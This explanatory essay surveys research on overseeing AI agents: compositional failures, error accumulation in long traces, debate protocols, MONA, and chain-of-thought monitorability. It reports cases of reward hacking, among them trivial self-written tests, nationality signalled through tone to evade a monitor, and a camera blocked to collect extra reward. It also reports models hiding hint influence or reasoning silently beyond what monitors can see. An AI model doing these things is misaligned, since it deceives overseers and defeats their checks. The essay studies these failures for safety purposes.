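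Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such gaps systematically. They examined three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data and whose core code had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 |
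| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The proved protocols themselves | 0 |

One server crashed because its developers assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's entire request. Another system's developers assumed a reliable network but used a communication method that can deliver the same message twice. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself.

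Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no bugs in the protocols, though they searched specifically for them. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so verification seems to work very well for the code it covers. The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, and a testing toolkit focused on them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three systems, all research prototypes, but it suggests that reviewers with limited time should look first at where parts meet.

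In 1988 the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that connecting two systems that each satisfy a security property can produce a system that doesn't. The property was, roughly, that the public can't learn from a system's announcements whether it has received secret messages. In a simplified version of his example, two programs send and receive secret messages. At an agreed moment, each announces whether it has handled an odd or even number of messages. Each also sends out dummy messages at random, so its announcement alone reveals nothing about what it has received.

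When the programs are connected so that everything one sends goes to the other, both count the same traffic between them, so their announcements match unless an odd number of messages has come in from outside. If one program announces "odd" and the other "even", the public knows that at least one secret message has arrived. Each program hid the secret messages only as long as nobody else counted its dummy messages, and now the other program counts them. McCullough also defined a stricter property that still holds after such connections. Designers can therefore sometimes choose a property that is compositional and still protects what they care about.

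### Stating what each part relies on

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard response to these failures. Engineers write down what each part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They prove each guarantee separately, then check that the other parts' guarantees satisfy each part's assumptions.

Suppose the two booksellers want to prove that if their prices start below $1,000, neither seller's price will ever exceed $1,000. Profnath charges 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, so if it assumes that bordeebook's price is at most $1,000, it can guarantee that its own is at most $998.30. Bordeebook charges 1.270589 times profnath's price, so if it assumes that profnath's price is at most $998.30, it can guarantee only that its own is at most $1,268.43. The proof fails because profnath's guarantee depends on bordeebook's price being at most $1,000. The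 sellers can see this without following the prices for 52 rounds.

A price ceiling can fix this. Bordeebook now charges 1.270589 times profnath's price or $1,000, whichever is lower, which guarantees the limit that profnath assumes. Each price depends only on the previous one, so we can start from the initial price and show, one price at a time, that every price stays within the limit, however long the programs run.

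The same method would have revealed the museum's problem.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | The catalogue copies stay at full size | Every duplicated photograph still has a full-size copy in the catalogue |
| Second agent | The archive holds a full-size copy of every photograph | The archive stays as it is and the catalogue holds smaller versions |

The first agent needs the full-size copies in the catalogue, but the second agent guarantees that it will replace them. Anyone who compared these entries would have found the conflict without reading the trace. The Ariane Inquiry Board similarly wrote that a declaration of a device's operating limits "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device", and that such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory.

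Verified compilers show that the approach can work on a large scale. A compiler translates a program written by people into instructions that a machine can run. CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, does this in a series of passes through intermediate languages, each with an exact definition of what every program in it does. CompCert's developers proved that each pass's output behaves only in ways that its input allows. If two consecutive passes each preserve behaviour, so does the pair, and by the same reasoning so does the whole series. Researchers testing compilers found thousands of bugs in ordinary ones but no test program that CompCert translated into wrong code.

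However, CompCert's task is unusually clear because the original program serves as the specification. Correct compilation doesn't depend on whether that program is a good one, so a verified compiler for Ariane's software would have preserved the faulty conversion.

### What an agent's steps lack

An agent rarely has anything like this to work from. The instruction "Free some space on the server" leaves out nearly everything the museum's staff would object to losing. English also has no exact definition of what each sentence commits its writer to, so nobody can prove that one message preserves the meaning of another. A language model may also fail to keep a guarantee it states.

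Readable steps provide part of what assume-guarantee reasoning needs. The museum's second agent wrote that the archive held full-size copies, which was the assumption that failed. A monitor could pick out such statements and have an ordinary program compare them with the files on the server. This is a good argument for keeping agents' reasoning in words. But the first agent never wrote that its deletion was safe only if the catalogue stayed unchanged, so a monitor could not have checked that assumption this way.

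An overseer can also have the scaffold enforce a rule instead of relying on the agents' own statements. Suppose the scaffold refuses any command that would leave a photograph without a full-size copy. The first agent could still delete the archive copies, but the scaffold would stop the second agent from shrinking the catalogue. If every photograph has a full-size copy at the start and no permitted command removes the last one, every photograph still has one at the end. This holds for any number of steps, for the same reason that validity passes along a proof, provided that the agents can't change files in any other way and the scaffold finishes one command before checking the next.

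Nobody has to understand the whole run to do this, which supports the view that oversight doesn't require such understanding. But it covers only the harms that people have defined precisely enough for a program to test. For example, a program can count full-size photographs far more easily than it can tell whether a summary leaves out a fact that a manager needed.

Researchers can measure how much contracts and enforced rules could achieve for agents. They could collect runs in which reviewers approved every step individually and count how many still ended in harm. They could then repeat the tasks with written assumptions and guarantees for each agent and a program that compares them. Finally, they could classify the remaining harmful runs, much as Fonseca and colleagues classified the bugs they found. If most of these runs violated conditions that would have been easy to write down, better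 specifications would solve much of the problem. If most violated conditions that nobody had thought of until the harm occurred, checking the parts would not be enough, and overseers would need a way to examine the combined effect of the steps.

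## Can a reader find the error in a long chain of plausible steps?

Failures that come from a single wrong step, rather than from a combination of sound ones, should be the easiest for a reader to catch because the error is on the page. But even a very low error rate produces mistakes in a long trace, and the reader doesn't know where to look.

Suppose a trace has 1,000 steps, each step is right with probability 0.999, and errors occur independently. The probability that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If a reviewer finds and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to one step in 10,000 and the probability of a flawless trace rises to about 0.90. But for a trace of 10,000 steps, the same quality of review gives a probability of only about 0.37. Better reviewing lets people rely on longer traces, but there is still a limit to how long those traces can be.

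In an early test by the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, worked out arithmetic expressions one step at a time. Its accuracy fell from 66 per cent with one level of nesting to 39 per cent with two and 17 per cent with three. Current models make far fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but people give them far longer tasks.

Errors are often not independent, since one misread instruction can spoil several steps. Suppose the 1,000 steps fall into 100 independent groups of ten, and each group is entirely wrong with probability 0.001 and otherwise entirely right. Each step is as reliable as before, but the probability of a flawless trace is now 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. If every trace instead had exactly one wrong step, the error rate per step would still be the same, but no trace would be flawless.

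Whether reviewers miss the same errors matters more for oversight. A second reviewer who independently catches nine in ten of the remaining errors raises the probability of a flawless trace from 0.90 to 0.99, but one who misses the same errors as the first adds nothing. Two copies of one model may well miss nearly all the same errors.

The philosopher David Makinson described a related puzzle in 1965, now known as the preface paradox. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain, since earlier books all turned out to contain some. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

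Much of the puzzle goes away if belief comes in degrees. An author who is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 claims, and thinks any errors are independent, should be only 37 per cent sure that the book has no errors. Similarly, a curator who approves 1,000 entries in a trace one at a time may be reasonable in approving each one and still have a poor reason to approve the whole trace.

### Letting two models argue

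In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for a person to judge an answer without reading everything behind it. Two models take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

In a recursive debate, one model supports its answer with several smaller claims. The other model disputes one of them, and the first must support that claim in the same way. This continues until the disputed claim is simple enough for the human to judge. If each claim splits into two, a tree with a million claims at the bottom has only 20 levels. The human therefore needs to judge only one path through the tree, provided the honest model picks the right branch each time.

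*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model goes through the function step by step, and the second disputes a single call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version from the one documented. A person can settle the dispute by checking which version the program uses, without understanding the rest of the code.

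Irving and colleagues also compared debate with direct judging in theory. A judge with limited computing time can directly settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably contains many harder problems. In a small experiment, debaters tried to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The judge in that experiment was a program, and the theoretical result assumes that the honest debater can always find the false claim, however much computation that takes.

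### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people played the debaters and the judges. Barnes and Christiano had revised the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from winning by evasion or ambiguity, but the obfuscated arguments problem remained. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong.

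The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, argues that it supports the answer, and then repeats the process with another subclaim. After many rounds, a wrong answer rests on many plausible claims, some of which are false, but nobody knows which ones.

A number puzzle shows why a long chain of plausible steps defeats an honest opponent. The only factor of 10,403 between 2 and 101 is 101, since 10,403 = 101 × 103. Suppose a dishonest model claims that this range contains no factor and supports the claim by repeatedly splitting the range in half.

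| Round | The dishonest model's two claims | The false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No factor from 2 to 51; none from 52 to 101 | 52 to 101 |
| 2 | No factor from 52 to 76; none from 77 to 101 | 77 to 101 |
| 3 | No factor from 77 to 89; none from 90 to 101 | 90 to 101 |
| 4 | No factor from 90 to 95; none from 96 to 101 | 96 to 101 |
| 5 | No factor from 96 to 98; none from 99 to 101 | 99 to 101 |
| 6 | No factor from 99 to 100; 101 is not a factor | 101 |

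An honest model that has the factor picks the false claim six times in a row, and the judge then has to do only one division. Without the factor, a model has to guess, and its chance of being right all six times is 1 in 64.

Now suppose the number has 617 digits and neither model can factor it. A quick test can still show that it has factors without finding any, so both models know that one of the two claims in the first round is false. The smallest factor could be anywhere up to about 10³⁰⁸, and reaching a single number takes more than 1,000 halvings. An honest model that has to guess at each halving has almost no chance of arriving at a factor. The judge checks one division, finds that the dishonest model was right about it, and wrongly declares that model the winner.

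Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone in practice, because the honest side could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. Their physics arguments had no such obvious sign of error, and they thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. The honest arguments were also long, some with around 30 claims when less than half the tree was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a claim at the bottom of the tree to favour the honest side.

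The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases. One side says the argument probably has no flaw, the other says it probably has one somewhere, and nearly every step anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would be enough to find its flaws. Suppose a reader has time to check 100 of 1,000 steps. If one wrong step ruins the conclusion, the reader has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If the conclusion is wrong only when at least 50 steps are wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them is over 99 per cent. Readable steps are therefore much more useful when a few mistakes would not change the conclusion.

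An honest agent that has made a mistake somewhere in a long plan presents its overseer with a record similar to that of an agent trying to deceive. Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts can often be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. An expert may rely on concepts and instincts learned from experience. If a model's answer relies on similar concepts and instincts, a readable argument for it may be long and unfamiliar even to the model, which might not detect an error in it.

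### Estimating where the flaw might be

One solution is to give up the single path through the tree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest model can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the models have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the large program, this would mean documenting every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

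Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the path through the tree but changes the second model's task. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator assigns a probability that it is true. The prover then splits the question into subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover picks a subclaim, labels its probability too high or too low, and splits that subclaim next. At the end of the path, a human judges a simple claim.

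The prover earns a small reward at the start if the estimator assigns its answer a high probability. After that, it earns a reward only by exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities. Each round compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims, and the last round compares its estimate with the human's judgement. The reward is proportional to the error, and the prover receives it only if it predicted whether the estimate was too high or too low.

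Suppose the prover splits the number puzzle into ten ranges and neither model can identify the one containing the factor. The estimator can give each range a 10 per cent chance. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten and still can't locate the factor, the next error is probably about 0.01. The prover has hidden the flaw so well that it can't prove the estimator wrong, so it gets very little reward. In the older form of debate, the honest model lost unless it could find the flaw.

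Let *d* be the depth of the tree and *p* the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. The number ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two bounds on the prover's average payoff:

honest prover: payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

any prover: payoff ≤ *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

The first bound holds for nearly all questions, against any estimator, if the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly and its argument is stable enough. For the second bound, they showed that for every prover, some estimator can keep the prover's payoff this low without using much more computation than the prover does. The margin η (eta) shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is right half the time can therefore expect at most about half of what an honest one earns. However, the bound on the estimator's computation grows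 roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so the splits have to be small.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε (epsilon) of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least ten of those 40 are mistaken. In the worst case, ten of the 40, picked at random, are always mistaken together. Each favourable study then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to fail. The conclusion is therefore at most four times as likely to be wrong as a single study, so ρ is 4.

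An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps is far less stable. If the errors never coincide, its conclusion is 1,000 times as likely to be wrong as any one step. Repeatedly halving the argument gives each split a ρ of 2, but it takes ten rounds to reach single steps. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. Here that is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which is no better than checking steps at random.

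If the only correct argument a prover can find is too unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An agent's work often includes both kinds of claim. One wrong file name can ruin a long task, while the conclusion of a drug report may still hold if several of its sources are bad.

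The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but each step of its construction uses the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way. An early version had an error in the main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected it.

Earlier experiments, with language models as both debaters and judges, gave some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list how to train provers and estimators in practice as an open question. Human judges may be a further weakness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used debate turns that kept the evidence and conclusions fixed but varied the wording that connected them. Buhl (2025), in *An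 alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, lists other conditions that would have to hold before debate could show that a system is safe. The system would have to become good at debating, doing well would have to mean that it was mostly honest, and it would have to stay honest in use, on work that could tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly address the second of these conditions.

### People working in small readable pieces

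Ought, the organisation behind the placebo experiment, had earlier tested how well people do when each sees only part of a problem. In late 2018, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles in a relay that Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and the code before passing them to someone new to the puzzle. They worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

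After the longest relay had passed through 41 people, the code still contained a one-line bug. Dozens of programmers could have read every line, but the problem was too large for any of them to find the bug in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled ten-page documents that had no clear next step and could take the whole turn to read. Progress was easier when an earlier participant had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

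Goldhaber and Evans warn against comparing the relay directly with solo work, because most players were new to the relay and were spread thinly over many puzzles. The time limit also makes the relay a poor guide to what AI agents can do, since a model can read ten pages in seconds. The relay is closer to the position of a human overseer, who may have only ten minutes to read a trace that agents took all night to produce.

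Ought then studied whether people could judge answers by dividing the work into small pieces. *What we do and why* (2019) describes an experiment in which a judge chose between two answers about a music review but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge would evaluate the answers to each in the same way. By then, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision.

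A later experiment by Ought (2020) had clearer results. Experts wrote claims about film reviews, supported them with subclaims and quotations, and added quotations that might refute them. Each judge saw a single step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid. The judges made 2,722 judgements on 49 claims. With the best settings for the larger arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and with other settings only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true.

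Under one such setting, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. One subclaim described the reviewer as excited that the film was spreading, and others described the film as political, but none linked the excitement to the politics. The reviewer had in fact welcomed the film's artistic view of history. At least four people evaluated each step, but extra judges help less when they tend to overlook the same thing.

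In a 2022 essay that he called deliberately one-sided, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are generally bad at dividing intellectual work, and that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would know this. He gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer, and who usually gets a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law, because the lawyer doesn't fully know what the owner wants. Wentworth saw the relay's failure as entirely predictable. In the discussion that followed, he added that a persuasive answer can pass up through many layers of an organisation whether or not it is correct, even if everyone is trying to help, so the errors that reach the top of a large enough system would be the most plausible ones.

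Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had also expected the relay to go badly but drew a different conclusion. He argued that copies of one model have less reason for office politics than employees do. Developers also have to work out a good procedure only once for every copy to follow, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but thought that people should then prioritize testing them on humans. He also agreed that markets and production lines divide work well, and was more hopeful about mathematics.

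They were mainly arguing about whether a divided system can solve hard problems. A system may do that well and still produce a trace in which nobody can find the one wrong step. Shah's reply therefore gives good reason to expect capable groups of agents, but less reason to think a person could check their work. Wentworth's point about persuasive errors applies directly to checking, because if agents pass on whatever looks right to them, reviewers with similar standards will tend to miss the same mistakes.

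### Rewarding only the steps an overseer approves

Shah is also the senior author of a proposal to stop training from producing plans that overseers can't follow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action includes what it makes possible later. An agent can therefore learn an early step whose only purpose is to set up a reward that it doesn't deserve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking if it takes at least two steps that would not have been enough separately. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what training maximises at each step:

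ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval of each step on how useful it seems for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only as far as the overseer considers each step a good idea, because it gains nothing from a step whose benefit the overseer can't recognize.

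Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three situations. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate, high-quality tests.

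In the second situation, even a careful reading may reveal little. A model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way avoided the penalty by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary. Given the same income and expenses, it wrote favourably about a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio but warned that an English teacher had "very little disposable income". Each sentence looked like a reasonable comment. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

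In the third experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole watched by a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both in and collect two rewards. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

MONA depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. Developers who reward agents for completing whole tasks use the kind of information that MONA excludes.

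MONA also reduces performance, because an agent will not learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They consider the risks from current systems limited, so they do not recommend MONA for them and would try better monitoring first. The evidence is also narrow, since the language models took only two steps per task and the longer plans occurred only on the grid.

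MONA also doesn't help with undesirable behaviour that needs only one step, such as writing a program that returns the tests' expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But smaller steps mean more approvals, and honest mistakes among them still add up. MONA removes a reason to learn harmful plans whose individual steps look harmless, but it doesn't help anyone find an accidental error in step 640.

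### Measuring detection as traces grow

To settle the question, researchers would need to measure how the chance of finding an error changes with the length of the trace. They could collect correct solutions of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, put one fatal error into half of them, and give readers the same time for each. They should also include wrong solutions by models trained to convince the readers, since planted errors may be easier to spot.

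If readers have time for 100 steps, random checking would find the error in all of the shortest traces, a tenth of the middle ones and a hundredth of the longest. If debate or an automatic monitor did far better on the longest traces while still accepting nearly all the correct solutions, that would be strong evidence that people can find errors in records too long to read. If they did no better than random checking, readable steps would protect people only when a trace was short or its conclusion would still hold despite several mistakes. Researchers would then need to find out how much of the work people give to agents is like the drug studies and how much is like a proof that fails if one line is wrong.

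## Does the written reasoning show what the model computes?

The arguments so far mostly depend on an agent's trace containing the steps that led to its actions. For tool calls, this is safe to assume as long as the scaffold records every call it carries out. It is less certain for the chain of thought, because a model may reach a decision through calculations it never puts into words, or write down reasons that had no influence on the decision. Even a careful reader would then be checking an incomplete or inaccurate account.

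### Visible, faithful and monitorable

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that people often confuse. Reasoning is visible if an observer can access some record of it. It is faithful if it reflects the internal computation that produced the output. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it more accurately than a simple baseline on cases held back for testing. It is localisable if researchers can find a small part of the network where intervening changes the behaviour predictably.

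In the museum's trace, the first agent wrote that exact duplicates were the safest files to delete. This reasoning is visible if the curator can open the trace, and faithful if the agent chose the duplicates because they seemed safe. If it chose them because their folder came first in a list, the text would be unfaithful, but a monitor could still use it to predict the deletion. A monitor may also lack the expertise to judge a trace that describes the computation correctly.

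The conclusions an observer can draw also depend on which record they have. Li and colleagues describe four tiers of access: the network's internal activations (the numbers it calculates as it runs), the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user finally sees. Information can be lost or distorted at each tier. For example, a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction, so a customer who reads only the summary may think the reasoning was more coherent than it was.

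In one of the two case studies, DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model with openly available weights, checked code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, then fixed the activations at their average value along that direction. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The result is modest evidence that the stated step corresponded to something inside the model that affected its answer.

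A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, then judged whether each analysis was correct. It chose the right label in only 42 per cent of cases. Calling every analysis correct would have been right in 53 per cent. In one case, the model claimed that stray null characters, which mark the end of a text in C, would make one function underestimate a text's length and another copy too much of it. But all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so this error cannot happen. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, and human reviewers rejected it.

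The other study had the opposite result. The researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. But seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change failed, so nobody could confirm that the traces were faithful. A rule that used only the final answers did just as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's accuracy.

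Li and colleagues conclude that evidence for one property does not establish another. Their experiments are small, and a stronger jury might have caught the mistake about null characters. But that possibility supports their view that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text.

### Why hard problems have to pass through the text

A Transformer's architecture forces it to use its text as working memory for any long enough series of dependent calculations, which is a reason to expect at least some important reasoning to appear in writing. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from propensity, a model's tendency to write down its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

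A trace with no sign of a harmful plan is some evidence that the model had no such plan if making one would have required written reasoning. It is much weaker evidence if the model could have made the plan silently. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a hard task requires written reasoning, only some of the reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text, so the incriminating part could still be missing. They also acknowledge that some dangerous actions, such as deleting the wrong folder, need very little reasoning.

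Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the argument measurable. A system's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation it can perform between one interpretable point and the next, counting only operations that have to wait for an earlier result. In symbols:

opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(*f*ᵤ) over all interpretable points *u*

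Here *f*ᵤ is the function that calculates point *u* from the interpretable points before it. Its depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes it. The circuit must be of reasonable size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any calculation.

Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. But there is no known general way to find the thousandth generation of the Game of Life without working through a long sequence of earlier ones. Many kinds of planning also seem to require long sequences of steps, which makes the measure relevant to oversight.

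Nobody can usually find the shallowest circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the network as its developers built it. Each operation may combine at most two numbers. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight, then replace negative results with zero | 2 |
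| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four products in two rounds, then replace negative results with zero | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, then add four products in two rounds | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of Google models, treats every token as interpretable. At the maximum text length, the bound on depth is 4,490 operations for the model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the larger model's bound.

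Other designs allow far more unseen computation. Let *L* be the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the number of values in each activation vector.

| Design | How information can travel without readable text | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Up through the layers, for one token at a time | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along from one token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
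| Model that reasons in unreadable vectors | From the last layer back to the first, again and again | Grows with the number of vectors |
| Model with a private memory that lasts between runs | Through the memory | No limit |

If both models have 60 layers and process 100,000 tokens, a path through the Transformer crosses 60 layers before it reaches a readable token, while a path through the recurrent network can have 100,060 steps. Switching from the Transformer to the recurrent network could therefore greatly weaken the argument from necessity, even if the new model's chain of thought looks the same.

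The bound describes the most a design permits, and a trained model may do much less. It also depends on treating the tokens as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing interpretability by checking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. If a model's words came to have meanings that human readers didn't know, the longest opaque path would run through the whole chain of thought, and a Transformer's bound would be far higher than the figures for Gemma.

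### Why the text may not explain the answer

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a chain of thought does not by itself explain how a model reached its answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated the technique as a way to interpret a model. They consider an explanation faithful only if its steps are sound, its conclusion depends on those steps, and it discloses every relevant cause of the conclusion. These conditions resemble Stuhlmüller's conditions for authentic reasoning.

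In one example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres long. The longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13, so the perimeter is 30. The model may write that the longest side is 16, but later add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and give the correct perimeter. Anyone who used the 16 would get 33. The model must have obtained the 13 in some way that the text doesn't show.

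A careful reader could notice that 16 had turned into 13, but an influence that leaves no sign in the text is harder to catch. When researchers inserted a suggested answer into questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. The models often wrote a derivation that ended at the suggested answer as if they had worked it out.

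This evidence conflicts less with Korbak and colleagues than it may seem to. A modern model can probably find the perimeter of that triangle without writing anything, so the argument from necessity gives no reason to expect faithful text there. But Barez and colleagues also cite difficult competition problems that models answered correctly despite nonsensical leaps, and suggest that the models used shortcuts such as memorised patterns. A model may therefore need less written reasoning for a problem than the problem's difficulty for people suggests.

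Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete, and recommend monitoring them as one layer of safety. The disagreement is mainly about what a reader may infer from them. An overseer who reads "I will delete the archive copies" can take it as a warning even if the stated reasons are false. But those reasons must be true for the overseer to learn from them why the agent did it and whether it would do so again.

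### How much models now do without writing

The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less reassuring a clean trace is. Researchers estimate this ability by making models answer without written reasoning and comparing the results with how long people take on the same problems. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the typical human time for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

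OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is far beyond that trend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's tests, describes mathematics problems that Astra solved without writing out any working. The hardest of these would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems solved by the best of the models tested earlier. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and Astra may have answered in seconds.

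*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to one hour on a broader set of tasks, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Astra solved nearly all of them, which makes a precise estimate difficult. The same researchers cite a UK AISI figure of 30 minutes for mathematics. Even this lower figure is five times the previous best of 6 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the horizon might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

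Part of the increase seems to come from making models better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, finds that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower score. Developers try to lower perplexity to make models more capable, so they can increase silent reasoning without intending to.

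OpenAI found that some changes to architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. If so, opaque serial depth helps explain the jump, because two passes through the layers would roughly double the depth without adding parameters. Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as looking up one item to find the next.

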